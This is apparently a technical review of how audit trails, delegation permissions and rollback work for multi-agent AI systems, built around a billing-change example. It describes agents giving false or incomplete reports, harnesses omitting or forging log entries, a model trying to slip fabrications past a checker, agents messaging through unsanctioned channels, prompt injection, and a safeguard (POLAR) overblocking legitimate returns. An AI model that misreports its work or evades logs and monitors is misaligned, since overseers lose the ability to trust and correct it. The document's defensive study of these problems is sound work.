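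Enforcing the rule proves that S could not use a permission that M lacked, but not that S used its permissions for the right purpose. The O'Reilly article compares reading a report to summarise it for a finance chief with reading it to send figures to an outside charting service. Both need the same read permission. The article also says that almost no current tooling forces permissions to shrink at each handover. Its author is developing a protocol that would do this, so has an interest in the claim, but the claim is consistent with Claude Code's default of passing on most of the parent's tools.

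Taken literally, the intersection rule also requires O to have the right to make refunds just so that N can have it, and the billing manager to have the right to alter database columns. This conflicts with the same O'Reilly article's recommendation that only the agent dealing with the bank should be able to move money, and not the bookkeeping agent that calls it.

One possible solution is what Tomašev and colleagues call meta-permissions, which govern the permissions that an agent may grant to others. O could be allowed to let other agents make refunds of up to $20 without being able to make any itself. The company would then have to check and record the right to grant a permission separately from the right to use it.

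### Seeing past the first handover

O never deals with S directly, so it needs another source of information about S's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose transitive accountability via attestation for a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. B monitors C, writes a summary of C's performance, signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. Their sample summary lists a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. A monitors B's ability to monitor C, and a trusted third party can certify B's methods. In the billing change, M would send O a signed report on S.

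Alternatively, the gateway could record every delegation boundary directly by logging the handover from M to S and each of S's calls. An auditor could then read these entries without relying on M's summary.

Suppose M makes an honest mistake. S creates a column that holds ten characters, but the new plan's name has fourteen. M checks that the column exists and signs a report that the task is complete, so the report is wrong even though its signature is valid. The direct record contains S's command, including the ten-character limit, but somebody still has to notice that ten is too few.

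A dishonest M is harder to deal with. M might tell S to delete an old column and leave the deletion out of the report, or delete the column itself and blame S. The signature shows O only that M signed this report and that nobody has changed it since. That may be useful later if M's operator denies sending it, but it doesn't help O discover the deletion. The direct record shows the deletion and the login used for it.

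Certification helps more with mistakes than with dishonesty, because an agent can monitor well during a test and omit things afterwards. Longer chains add risk. If three successive reports each have an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is about 86%.

There are still good reasons to use attestation. B may not want to reveal its suppliers to A, A may have no contract with C, and the three may use incompatible monitoring systems. B can also judge the quality of C's work, which a list of calls doesn't show. For the billing change, where one company controls all four agents, direct records are clearly better. Between companies, a signed report may be the most that A can get. A's contract should then require B to keep the underlying records for an auditor.

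### Who did it, who authorised it and who answers for it

The answers to these questions can be three different parties, though people often treat them as a single question. *SARC* separates some of these parties by requiring each log entry to identify the whole chain, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority in force, and the constraints checked with their results.

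If M tells S to delete an old column and S complies, S performed the deletion but M chose it. S's credential allowed the deletion because it covers any change to the table's columns, but the delegation did not, because M's task allowed S only to add a column. The manager had approved a price change and probably never thought about columns. An entry marked only "authorised" does not record these differences.

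The company answers to its customers for the damage. Inside the company, blame might fall on the engineer who gave S such a broad credential, or on whoever decided to run the job without supervision. The audit trail provides facts for deciding who is to blame, but the decision depends on law, contracts and people's duties.

The difference between authority and intention also matters when somebody manipulates an agent. Hidden text in a customer's record might lead N to refund the wrong person. The gateway would correctly link that refund to N's delegation, but *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* explicitly states that such a link doesn't establish intent, so the entry isn't evidence that the manager wanted the payment.

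Long delegation chains can weaken responsibility even without an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may carry out any instruction that their safety rules don't clearly forbid, so each becomes "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. If M had asked O whether it should delete anything, the trail would also have shown who made the decision.

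Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, is responsible for keeping all the agents' records consistent with one another, even where the work crosses organisational boundaries. The resulting guidance had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and calls its findings on agents exploratory.

Other proposals divide the work differently without directly disputing the Singapore position. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft includes the option of separate stores for each agent, which would spread the work among several operators. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a central orchestrator is a single point of failure. Their warning is about running tasks, but it also applies to an audit trail if the orchestration layer holds the only complete copy.

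The Singapore position gives a clear answer for the billing change, because one company runs O and everything below it. It is harder to apply to the flight booking, where the traveller, the booking agency and the airline each have their own agent and nobody operates a layer covering all three.

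## Who writes the record, and whether it can be checked

Records can be consistent and still false, even when one operator is responsible for them. The harness that ran the agent under investigation usually writes the log too. If M's harness logs that M started and that M stopped with an error, but omits the 150 plan changes in between, the log is consistent with M's false report that no customer had moved, and nothing in it looks wrong.

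This log has integrity because nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it is incomplete because some events have no entry. The usual cryptographic protections for logs provide only integrity.

### A hash chain with three entries

The digests in D-17 come from a hash function, and even a tiny change to a text produces a different digest, or hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

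*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h*₀. If M's harness had logged everything, a shortened version of its log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 14:05, M starts work under D-17 | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
| *e*₂ | 14:20, M has moved 150 customers | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
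| *e*₃ | 14:21, M stops with an error | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

Suppose somebody later deletes *e*₂ to make the log match M's report. An auditor who recalculates the last hash now has to use *h*₁ in place of *h*₂, so the result doesn't match the stored *h*₃. Changing one digit in *e*₂ would also break the chain.

The chain fails against anyone who can also rewrite the hashes. After deleting *e*₂, that person can calculate a new hash for *e*₃ from *h*₁ and replace the stored one, and the two remaining entries will verify. The chain also doesn't reveal the removal of *e*₃, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the tenth, the last event in the log. Adding a combined hash for every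 batch of 100 events exposed those too.

### Signatures and outside anchors

A digital signature makes a log harder to rewrite. The writer signs the log with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who edits the log without the private key can't sign the new version. But if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can rewrite the log and sign it again.

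The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Engineers call this copy an anchor or a checkpoint, but it is unrelated to the saved states used for rollback. If the company sends *h*₃ to its accountants at 14:30, every later version of the log has to reproduce *h*₃. The anchor protects only the entries that existed at 14:30, so less frequent anchoring leaves more of the log open to rewriting.

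Anchors can also expose a company that shows different logs to different people. Each version has its own valid hash chain, so none looks false by itself. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created such versions, only their set-up with anchors on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) detected them. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For an internal audit, they recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

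| What happens to the log | Does a chain expose it? | With signatures? | With an outside anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits a middle entry but not the hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | No | Yes, unless that person has the key | Yes, if the entry is older than the last anchor |
| Somebody removes the last entries | No | No | Yes, if they are older than the last anchor |
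| The harness never writes an entry | No | No | No |
| The harness writes a false entry | No | No | No |

The harness calculates each hash from the text it writes, so an event it leaves out does not affect any hash, signature or anchor.

*Auditable Agents* grades the integrity of a log on four levels:

- Level 0: no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed
- Level 1: append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them
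- Level 2: hash-chained
- Level 3: signed, so a third party can check the entries

The log without the 150 plan changes could reach Level 3. The scale also has no separate level for outside anchors, so a harness that can sign a rewritten log with its own key would get the top grade. The scale is best read as a measure of how hard existing entries are to alter.

Signatures are more useful when a person makes them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a record for restarting a halted agent. The software assembles the evidence, and a named person signs it together with her decision. The software can't forge her signature, and any change she makes to the evidence can be detected. The company can also require signatures from two people in case one key is stolen. With that requirement, all 2,000 attempts using a single stolen key failed in Fernandez's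 test. But the software still writes the evidence, so the person may be basing her decision on a false account.

### Why a log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao proves this point by comparing two possible histories that leave the same log. The claim to be checked is that the manager approved every refund N made. In one history, N makes refunds *a* and *b*, both with her approval. In the other, N also makes refund *c* without her approval, and N's log omits it. The log contains only *a* and *b* in both cases.

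An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict on both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if refund *c* happened and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the auditor can only safely answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because they cover the entries for *a* and *b* and verify in both histories.

The claim is easier to contradict than to support. One genuine refund without an approval contradicts it, if the log of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs a second writer, a party other than the agent and its harness that independently records the same events, such as the payment provider in the case of refunds. Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. The auditor looks up each logged refund in the provider's list to check that it happened, and each of the provider's refunds in the log to check that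 none are missing. Financial auditors already run both tests on company accounts.

A second record can reveal a gap without explaining it. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the cause open until another record shows who sent the email.

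The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents any, and that the independent writer is accurate. The result concerns what evidence can establish, and Zhao did not test the method on a running system.

### What current agent software records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

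A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last framework partial credit. People rechecked 33 of the audit's findings, not including this one, and agreed with 26. The audit excluded Claude Code, whose source isn't public. The result is therefore good evidence about open-source coding agents but weaker evidence about commercial products.

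The same researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and changed aider's harness to write false records. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with an unmodified SWE-agent, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. The researchers found that 33 of the study's 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from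 SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from an individual record whether it was affected.

If M proposed three database changes in one reply and its harness behaved like this, the log would omit the proposal. The database would be unharmed because the harness would have run none of the three calls. But an investigator asking why M later made only one change would lack the most useful evidence.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

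Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could detect false records without a second account. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, then gave three language models the records, the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. The records were clearly useful for debugging. The models identified the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

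Spotting alterations was much harder. The researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. Readers saw one record at a time and had to say whether somebody had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
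| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% comes with many false alarms. If one record in twenty had been altered, about nine in ten of its alarms would concern clean records. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by refining the alterations until a strong model couldn't tell the altered copies from the originals side by side. Cruder alterations would presumably be easier to find.

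Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it suspected the honest records more often. Claude flagged all 14 invented sentences when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted every one as the agent's own report.

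The models also overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. They labelled each passage they cited as supported or not, and the share they labelled supported was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. Using another model to audit M's log therefore calls for caution, since it may identify the fault correctly and still accept M's unsupported account of how the fault arose.

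### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

The study's remedy was a ledger written by separate software. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file the harness changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Items found only in the ledger were omissions from the record, and items found only in the record were inventions or alterations.

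The most convincing test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions and alterations flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

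The comparison detected alterations in 109 of another 115 altered records, which were not used to write the rules for splitting records into items. Harnesses legitimately add some text, so the program needs a list of exemptions. It wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance. It wrongly flagged only one with the full list, but they had written part of that list after reading these records. A company that introduced such a check would probably need a similar period of adjustment for each harness.

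A model with access to the rules then tried to add fabrications to the record without being detected. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the original check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. In a second round, allowing each ledger sentence to match only one sentence in the record stopped these attempts, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

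Recording both the model's traffic and the processes also helped reveal tampering. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the ledger recorded the false result in the model's traffic. But the ledger also recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. The ledger has only the exit code for a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model.

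### Applying this to delegated work

As described, these experiments had a single model driving one harness on a coding task for at most seven minutes. The description mentions no sub-agents, so the results don't show how well an outside ledger would capture a handover from O to M or what M passed on to S.

The method should partly extend to delegation. O's prompt to M would appear in the ledger twice, as part of O's reply and as part of M's first request to the model. If the harness changed the prompt in between, the two copies would differ. But requests from four agents would arrive mixed together, so the ledger would need a separate login or delegation identifier for each agent, just as the gateway does. Delegation would also make one gap in the method more serious. The check for inventions skips the prompts in a record, because the harness normally writes them and no other party sees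 their source. A sub-agent's instructions are one of these prompts, so somebody could add an instruction to M's record that O never gave. The check would miss it unless its designers extended it to compare prompts with O's replies.

Some effects also fall outside the ledger. It records processes and files on the company's side, but a refund happens at the payment provider. Zhao suggests naming a second writer for every class of consequential action. For the billing change, the list might look like this:

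| Event | Second writer | What its record wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| O hands work to M | The gateway, or the model provider | Messages that bypass both |
| M changes a customer's plan | The database, in its own list of changes | The delegation, unless the gateway passes it on |
| N makes a refund | The payment provider | Whether the manager approved it |
| N sends an email | The email service | Which instruction N was following |
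| The manager approves the refunds | The authorization server | What she understood |

Most of these records already exist, but usually no one compares them. The company could make that comparison after the job and before it accepts M's report.

### Recording an action before it runs

Comparison finds missing entries afterwards. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which a gateway outside the agents checks every proposed action and commits an entry to an append-only store before letting the action through. The entry contains the action, the agent, its authority, the parameters and the decision. If the gateway can't reach the store, it blocks the action.

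Muruaga calls the resulting trail complete because no action runs without evidence, but like any gateway's record, it would miss S connecting directly to the database. The entries also form a hash chain. Muruaga acknowledges that someone could delete the most recent entries unnoticed unless the store prevents this or an outside party holds the latest hash.

An entry written before an action shows that the gateway allowed it, but not that it succeeded. Suppose the gateway records that M may move customer 151, and then the connection to the database fails. The customer may or may not have been moved. The trail needs a second entry for the result, and if that entry is missing, somebody has to check the database. Writing the first entry in advance is still better than logging only afterwards, because a crash leaves an entry to investigate when there might otherwise be no trace of the attempt.

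The drawback is that work stops when the log fails. If the store went down after M had moved 150 customers, the other 250 would stay on the old plan until it recovered. Anyone able to disable the store could also halt the company's agents. The same rule would block a rollback, because the new charges that reverse N's refunds must also pass through the gateway. A company that adopts this design needs a second store or a manual procedure that keeps its own record. It also needs to keep the store separate from anything that a restore would return to an earlier state.

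Bindschaedler and colleagues accept more risk when the service that holds their anchors is unavailable. Actions continue without new anchors, and the stretch of log that somebody could rewrite grows until the connection returns. The two policies can work together because they deal with different failures. If the store is down, the next action leaves no evidence, whereas a late anchor only means that existing evidence is temporarily less protected. It seems reasonable to stop refunds and schema changes when the store is down, but to let them continue when only the anchor is late.

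### What recording costs

The published figures differ in what they include.

| Source | Added time or storage | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditable Agents* | 8.3 milliseconds per call (median) | The whole interception by Aegis: extracting the call's content, a network request, risk classification and policy checks |
| Muruaga | 0.05 milliseconds per action (median), 0.24 at the 99th percentile | Authorization checks on an idle laptop processor, without network delays or writing to the evidence store |
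| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 milliseconds per event (median), 30 at the 99th percentile; 512 bytes per event | Formatting, hashing, batching and signing, without sending the anchor |
| Dai and colleagues | A ledger 1.08 to 2.78 times the size of the records it checks | Storage only; the larger figure includes repeated copies of files that two harnesses rewrite at every step |

The 8.3 milliseconds therefore includes more than logging. It is probably the most realistic figure for a company that wants to check calls as well as record them, since it includes a network request. Muruaga's figure omits the wait for a remote store to confirm the entry, which is the slowest part of recording before acting. The 0.048 milliseconds is also a total, and plain, unprotected logging took 0.020 milliseconds in the same test.

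An extra 8.3 milliseconds for each of N's 800 emails and refunds would add about 6.6 seconds in total. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, with one anchor for every 100 events, would cost $2.30, although the price depends on fees and exchange rates. Connecting every tool, investigating mismatches and storing customers' data a second time would probably cost more.

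### When the second writer is wrong or dishonest

A mismatch shows that at least one of two records is wrong, but not which. The payment provider might list a refund twice because of its own software error, and an auditor who trusted the provider without checking would wrongly conclude that N had paid a customer $40. A third record, such as the customer's bank statement, could show which one is wrong. The exemption lists in *Hearsay* can also cause errors, since a rule that ignores too much can hide a fabrication.

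Collusion is harder to deal with, because engineers who run both the harness and the ledger can change both. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked the harness from writing to the ledger and let it reach the network only through the software that recorded its traffic. This protects the ledger against the harness but not against someone who operates both. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. They say that without such copies, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

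With the provider's copies, a false record would require two organisations to cooperate, but some trust is still needed because the provider might also lose or alter its copies. The payment provider is a good second writer because it has its own accounts to balance and little to gain from hiding N's mistakes. A logging team that reports to the manager who ordered the billing change is a weaker choice, however good its software. An outside anchor fixes what the two parties have already written, so it helps if they decide to collude later but not if they agreed on a false account from the start.

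### Communication outside the record

Any recorder separate from the agents captures only what passes through the point where it is installed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise a complete record, because their recorder misses any action that bypasses the gateway and any communication between agents outside it. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to secretly switch off the recording, but it wouldn't reveal a channel that the gateway doesn't cover.

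METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. The agents were involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

If the network is restricted so that the gateway is M's only route to anything outside its own process, M can't contact N through an unknown website without leaving a trace. But M could still write a message to N in the notes field of a customer's record. The gateway would log M's write and N's later read under the correct delegations, but the trail would have no delegation record for what M asked N to do. An auditor could search for text that one agent wrote and another read, but agents that share a customer table will produce many such pairs in ordinary work.

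## What can be undone and what can only be compensated

Suppose the manager cancels the price change at 15:00 and has a trustworthy record of everything the four agents did. By then 150 customers are on the new plan, the table has a new column, and N has sent 400 emails and $8,000 in refunds. The company can completely reverse some of these actions, can reverse others only with some loss, and can't reverse the rest.

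### Three operations called rollback

Engineers use the word "rollback" for three operations:

- Restoring an agent's own state returns its context and working files to a checkpoint. If the company restores M to 13:58, M's context no longer mentions the customers it moved, but they stay on the new plan.
- Unwinding a workflow reverses the completed steps of a half-finished job. Here that means putting the 150 customers back on their old plans and removing the column.
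- Reversing external effects deals with changes in other people's systems. The refunds are at the payment provider and the emails are in customers' inboxes, where the company has no checkpoint to restore.

The word "rollback" can obscure the difference between undoing an action and compensating for it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) wants policy software to be able to roll back a committed effect as well as allow or deny an action. Rolling back a refund can only mean making a new payment in the other direction.

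Restoring the agent is often not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restore would replay. If O's prompt to M named the wrong plan, for example, a restored M would start from the same prompt and probably make the same mistake. These counts are rough because a language model annotated the runs. Most of the tasks were question answering, which usually changes little in outside systems, so restoring the agent could well be enough less often for work like the billing change.

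The same researchers describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would leave the account renamed.

There is still little research on reversal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of that information. The paper describes its collection as selective rather than complete, and it is better evidence of what researchers study than of what companies use.

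### Restoring files, processes and database rows

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built a runtime that takes snapshots of an agent's surroundings between tool calls. The agent's local tools run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. A snapshot has four steps:

1. The runtime waits for current calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, and marks the current version of the files.
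3. It notes how far the agent has got in its sequence of calls to outside services.
4. It lets the programs continue.

Planarian saves the memory of running programs as well as the files, because a program that is still running may hold newer data in memory and write it over the restored files. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, reverses the calls made to outside services since the save, restores the files, and then restarts the programs from their saved memory.

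The agent's runtime can't freeze a remote database, so Planarian sends each database command through a proxy, which adds one command before it and another after it. When M moves customers to the new plan, the proxy copies the old rows from the database, runs M's update, and records which rows changed. All three commands form one transaction, so they succeed or fail together. The proxy can later restore the old values without relying on M to supply them, or delete any rows that M added.

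The proxy logs the reversing action only after the transaction succeeds. A crash between those two steps could apparently leave the old values in the database without the log entry needed to restore them, so an operator should check for them afterward. The prototype also handles only SQL databases and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a clerk moved customer 118 to a third plan at 14:40, writing back the old value would erase her change too.

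The overhead is small. With a snapshot after every call, Guo and colleagues measured 1% extra completion time on nine system-administration tasks and about 3% on 50 database tasks that included a rollback. Full snapshots added 20% on the same administration tasks. Planarian's cost is low partly because it can take most snapshots while the model is still producing its next reply. (The paper's most striking result, a 15-fold improvement, is the score of an agent that could retry from saved points in a Mario game. It has little bearing on repairing damage.)

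A restore also requires deciding what the agent should know afterwards. If M's context still lists 150 moved customers when the database has none, M may skip them. If the context has no record of the first attempt, M may repeat the failure. Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a description of the restored state and earlier attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the context and the environment but keeps a separate memory of previous attempts.

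### Sagas and compensation

Database researchers faced long jobs with visible intermediate effects well before language models existed. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately. Every step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. If the job fails after *k* steps, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

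*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The order of undoing matters because later steps build on earlier ones. S added the column (*T*₁) before M filled it (*T*₂), so the company should write back the old plans before it deletes the column. If it deletes the column first, it loses the list of who is on the new plan, unless it has saved that list elsewhere.

A compensation leaves the original action in place. If N refunds $20 and the company then charges $20, the customer's statement shows both. In the meantime she may have spent the money or called to ask what it was for. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a holiday booking with a refundable flight, a hotel that charges a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email that nobody can unsend. A saga can cancel the flight, and can cancel the hotel by paying the fee, but it has no compensation for the email.

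Compensations can also fail. When the company tries to charge 400 customers again, some cards will have expired and some banks will decline the charge. If 12 charges fail, the company is still $240 short. Atomix, the runtime that Mohammadi and colleagues built, reports such an outcome as "unresolved" and passes it to the operator. An audit trail that recorded the rollback as successful after 388 of 400 charges would be no better than M's false report.

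Atomix runs compensations in reverse order of dependency. That order also suggests which compensations can go ahead after one fails, although the company would have to specify this. A declined charge needn't delay the plan changes, because they don't depend on it. But if the database rejects the old plan for even one customer, deleting the column has to wait.

### Holding effects back until commit

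Once an email has left the system, no restore can recall it. Compensation can't make a customer forget it either, so the only complete remedy is to stop it from being sent. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing call the problem of deciding when to release such an effect the output commit problem. Agents that send an email as soon as they have written it release it too early, before anyone knows whether the rest of the job has worked.

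Staging postpones the release. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, implement it as follows:

1. The runtime applies local changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees them in its later reads, but nobody else does.
2. It puts external actions in an outbox, along with their destination, their content and the earlier results they came from.
3. Before anything becomes final, it checks the local changes and the waiting actions together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy.
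4. If they pass, it commits, which means that it makes the local changes real and releases the approved actions. If they fail, it discards both.

In the billing change, N's emails and refunds would wait in the outbox while M worked. The runtime could then check the database, find that only 150 of the 400 customers were on the new plan, and discard everything in the outbox, so no customer would hear of the failed attempt. The company would have to write this check itself.

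Staging has drawbacks. N receives only an acknowledgement that its refund is in the queue, so it can't react if the provider later declines the payment. An agent that needs a real answer before it can continue, such as a flight confirmation, can't wait for the end of the job. Atomix therefore makes reservations immediately, with a compensation ready, and holds back only actions it can't reverse.

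The release can also fail halfway. If the email service breaks down after 250 messages, 250 customers know about the new plan and 150 don't. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no software above the tools can make separate outside services commit as one unit unless those services support it. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects it had already released.

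The experiments support staging for the cases it covers. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which a risk arose from several steps together, such as an agent reading a secret from a log, summarising it and then preparing to send it. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods adapted from existing defences prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop risks they didn't think of. When the researchers approved every action, the average task took 23% longer, including the wait for approval.

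In tests of five scripted failures, each run three times, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences because it ignored files Git wasn't tracking. Cordon's timing covers only local changes kept in its shadow copy, not the time needed to recover $8,000.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the release of emails more directly. They ran 500 trials in which something went wrong and the email should not have gone out, and 500 in which it should have. Every method delivered all the valid emails.

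| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two older methods also let none through, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix has less of an advantage when the aim is only to finish the job. With faults in about 30% of tool calls, it cleanly completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks. Returning to a checkpoint and running again cleanly completed 16, a statistical tie.

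### Classifying the billing change

The four agents' actions fall into four classes. An action is restorable if the company can return to the earlier state, and compensable if a new action can make up for its main effect. It is partly compensable if some loss remains after that new action, and irreversible if nothing offsets the effect itself.

| Action | Class | Reversal | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
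| A prompt or report enters another agent's context | Restorable | Return the receiving agent to an earlier checkpoint | Anything that agent has already done |
| S adds the column | Restorable | Delete it after writing back the old plans | Nothing, if no other program uses it |
| M moves a customer to the new plan | Restorable until the next bill | Write back the saved old plan | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the new plan |
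| O gives M a credential | Compensable | Revoke it | Whatever M did with it |
| N refunds $20 | Compensable | Charge the customer $20 | Two entries on her statement, and perhaps a failed charge |
| M or N puts an account on hold | Partly compensable | Lift the hold | Purchases the customer couldn't make |
| The company bills a customer at the new price | Partly compensable | Credit the difference | Any overdraft fee at her bank |
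| N sends an email | Irreversible | None | What the customer has read |

Writing back an old plan is strictly a new action, which Guo and colleagues call a compensation. It is listed as restorable in the table because the company controls the stored data and has the exact earlier value. The refund is irreversible only in that nobody can erase it, but successfully charging the customer recovers the money. A correction email can limit the harm from the first email, though a customer who has already cancelled her contract in anger may not read it.

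An action's class can change over time. An email is restorable while it is in the outbox, because the runtime can delete it, but becomes irreversible once it is sent. A plan change becomes harder to reverse once the billing system uses it. The company could therefore make the job safer by running M just after the monthly bills go out, which would leave several weeks to restore the old plans.

### Who supplies the reversal

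A developer can write the reversal in advance. In Atomix, each tool has a short piece of code, called an adapter, that states the class of the tool's effects and how to compensate for them. The registered reversals in D-17 are also written in advance. Developers can test such reversals before any agent runs, but they have to write one for every tool, and a general rule such as "write back the old plan" doesn't record what customer 118's old plan was.

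The runtime can supply that missing value by saving it just before the change, as Planarian does. To do this, the runtime has to identify from the command what to save, which is practical for database rows but much harder for an unfamiliar web service. The two approaches therefore work best together, with the developer providing the method and the runtime providing the values.

A model can also write the compensations. SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, applies sagas to agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM as generating compensations while it constructs the workflow and running them in reverse order after a failure. This could cover tools for which nobody has written a rule. But a model that misunderstands a tool may make the same mistake in a forward step and its compensation, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the company needs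 the compensation.

POLAR uses rules that people write. Before an agent's tool call runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal gets the full weight *w*, which expresses the rule-writer's confidence in the rule. Some reversals count only while a condition holds in the current data. A compensation gets *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible action gets 0. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the version that Kang and colleagues tested blocks any tool call whose sequence scores below 0.80.

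With invented weights, writing back a plan might score 1, and charging back a refund might score 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. Either action would pass on its own. A sequence that also included the email would score 0, so POLAR would block it.

That would stop the billing change altogether, although the manager wants the emails to go out. Results from Kang and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem. They tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

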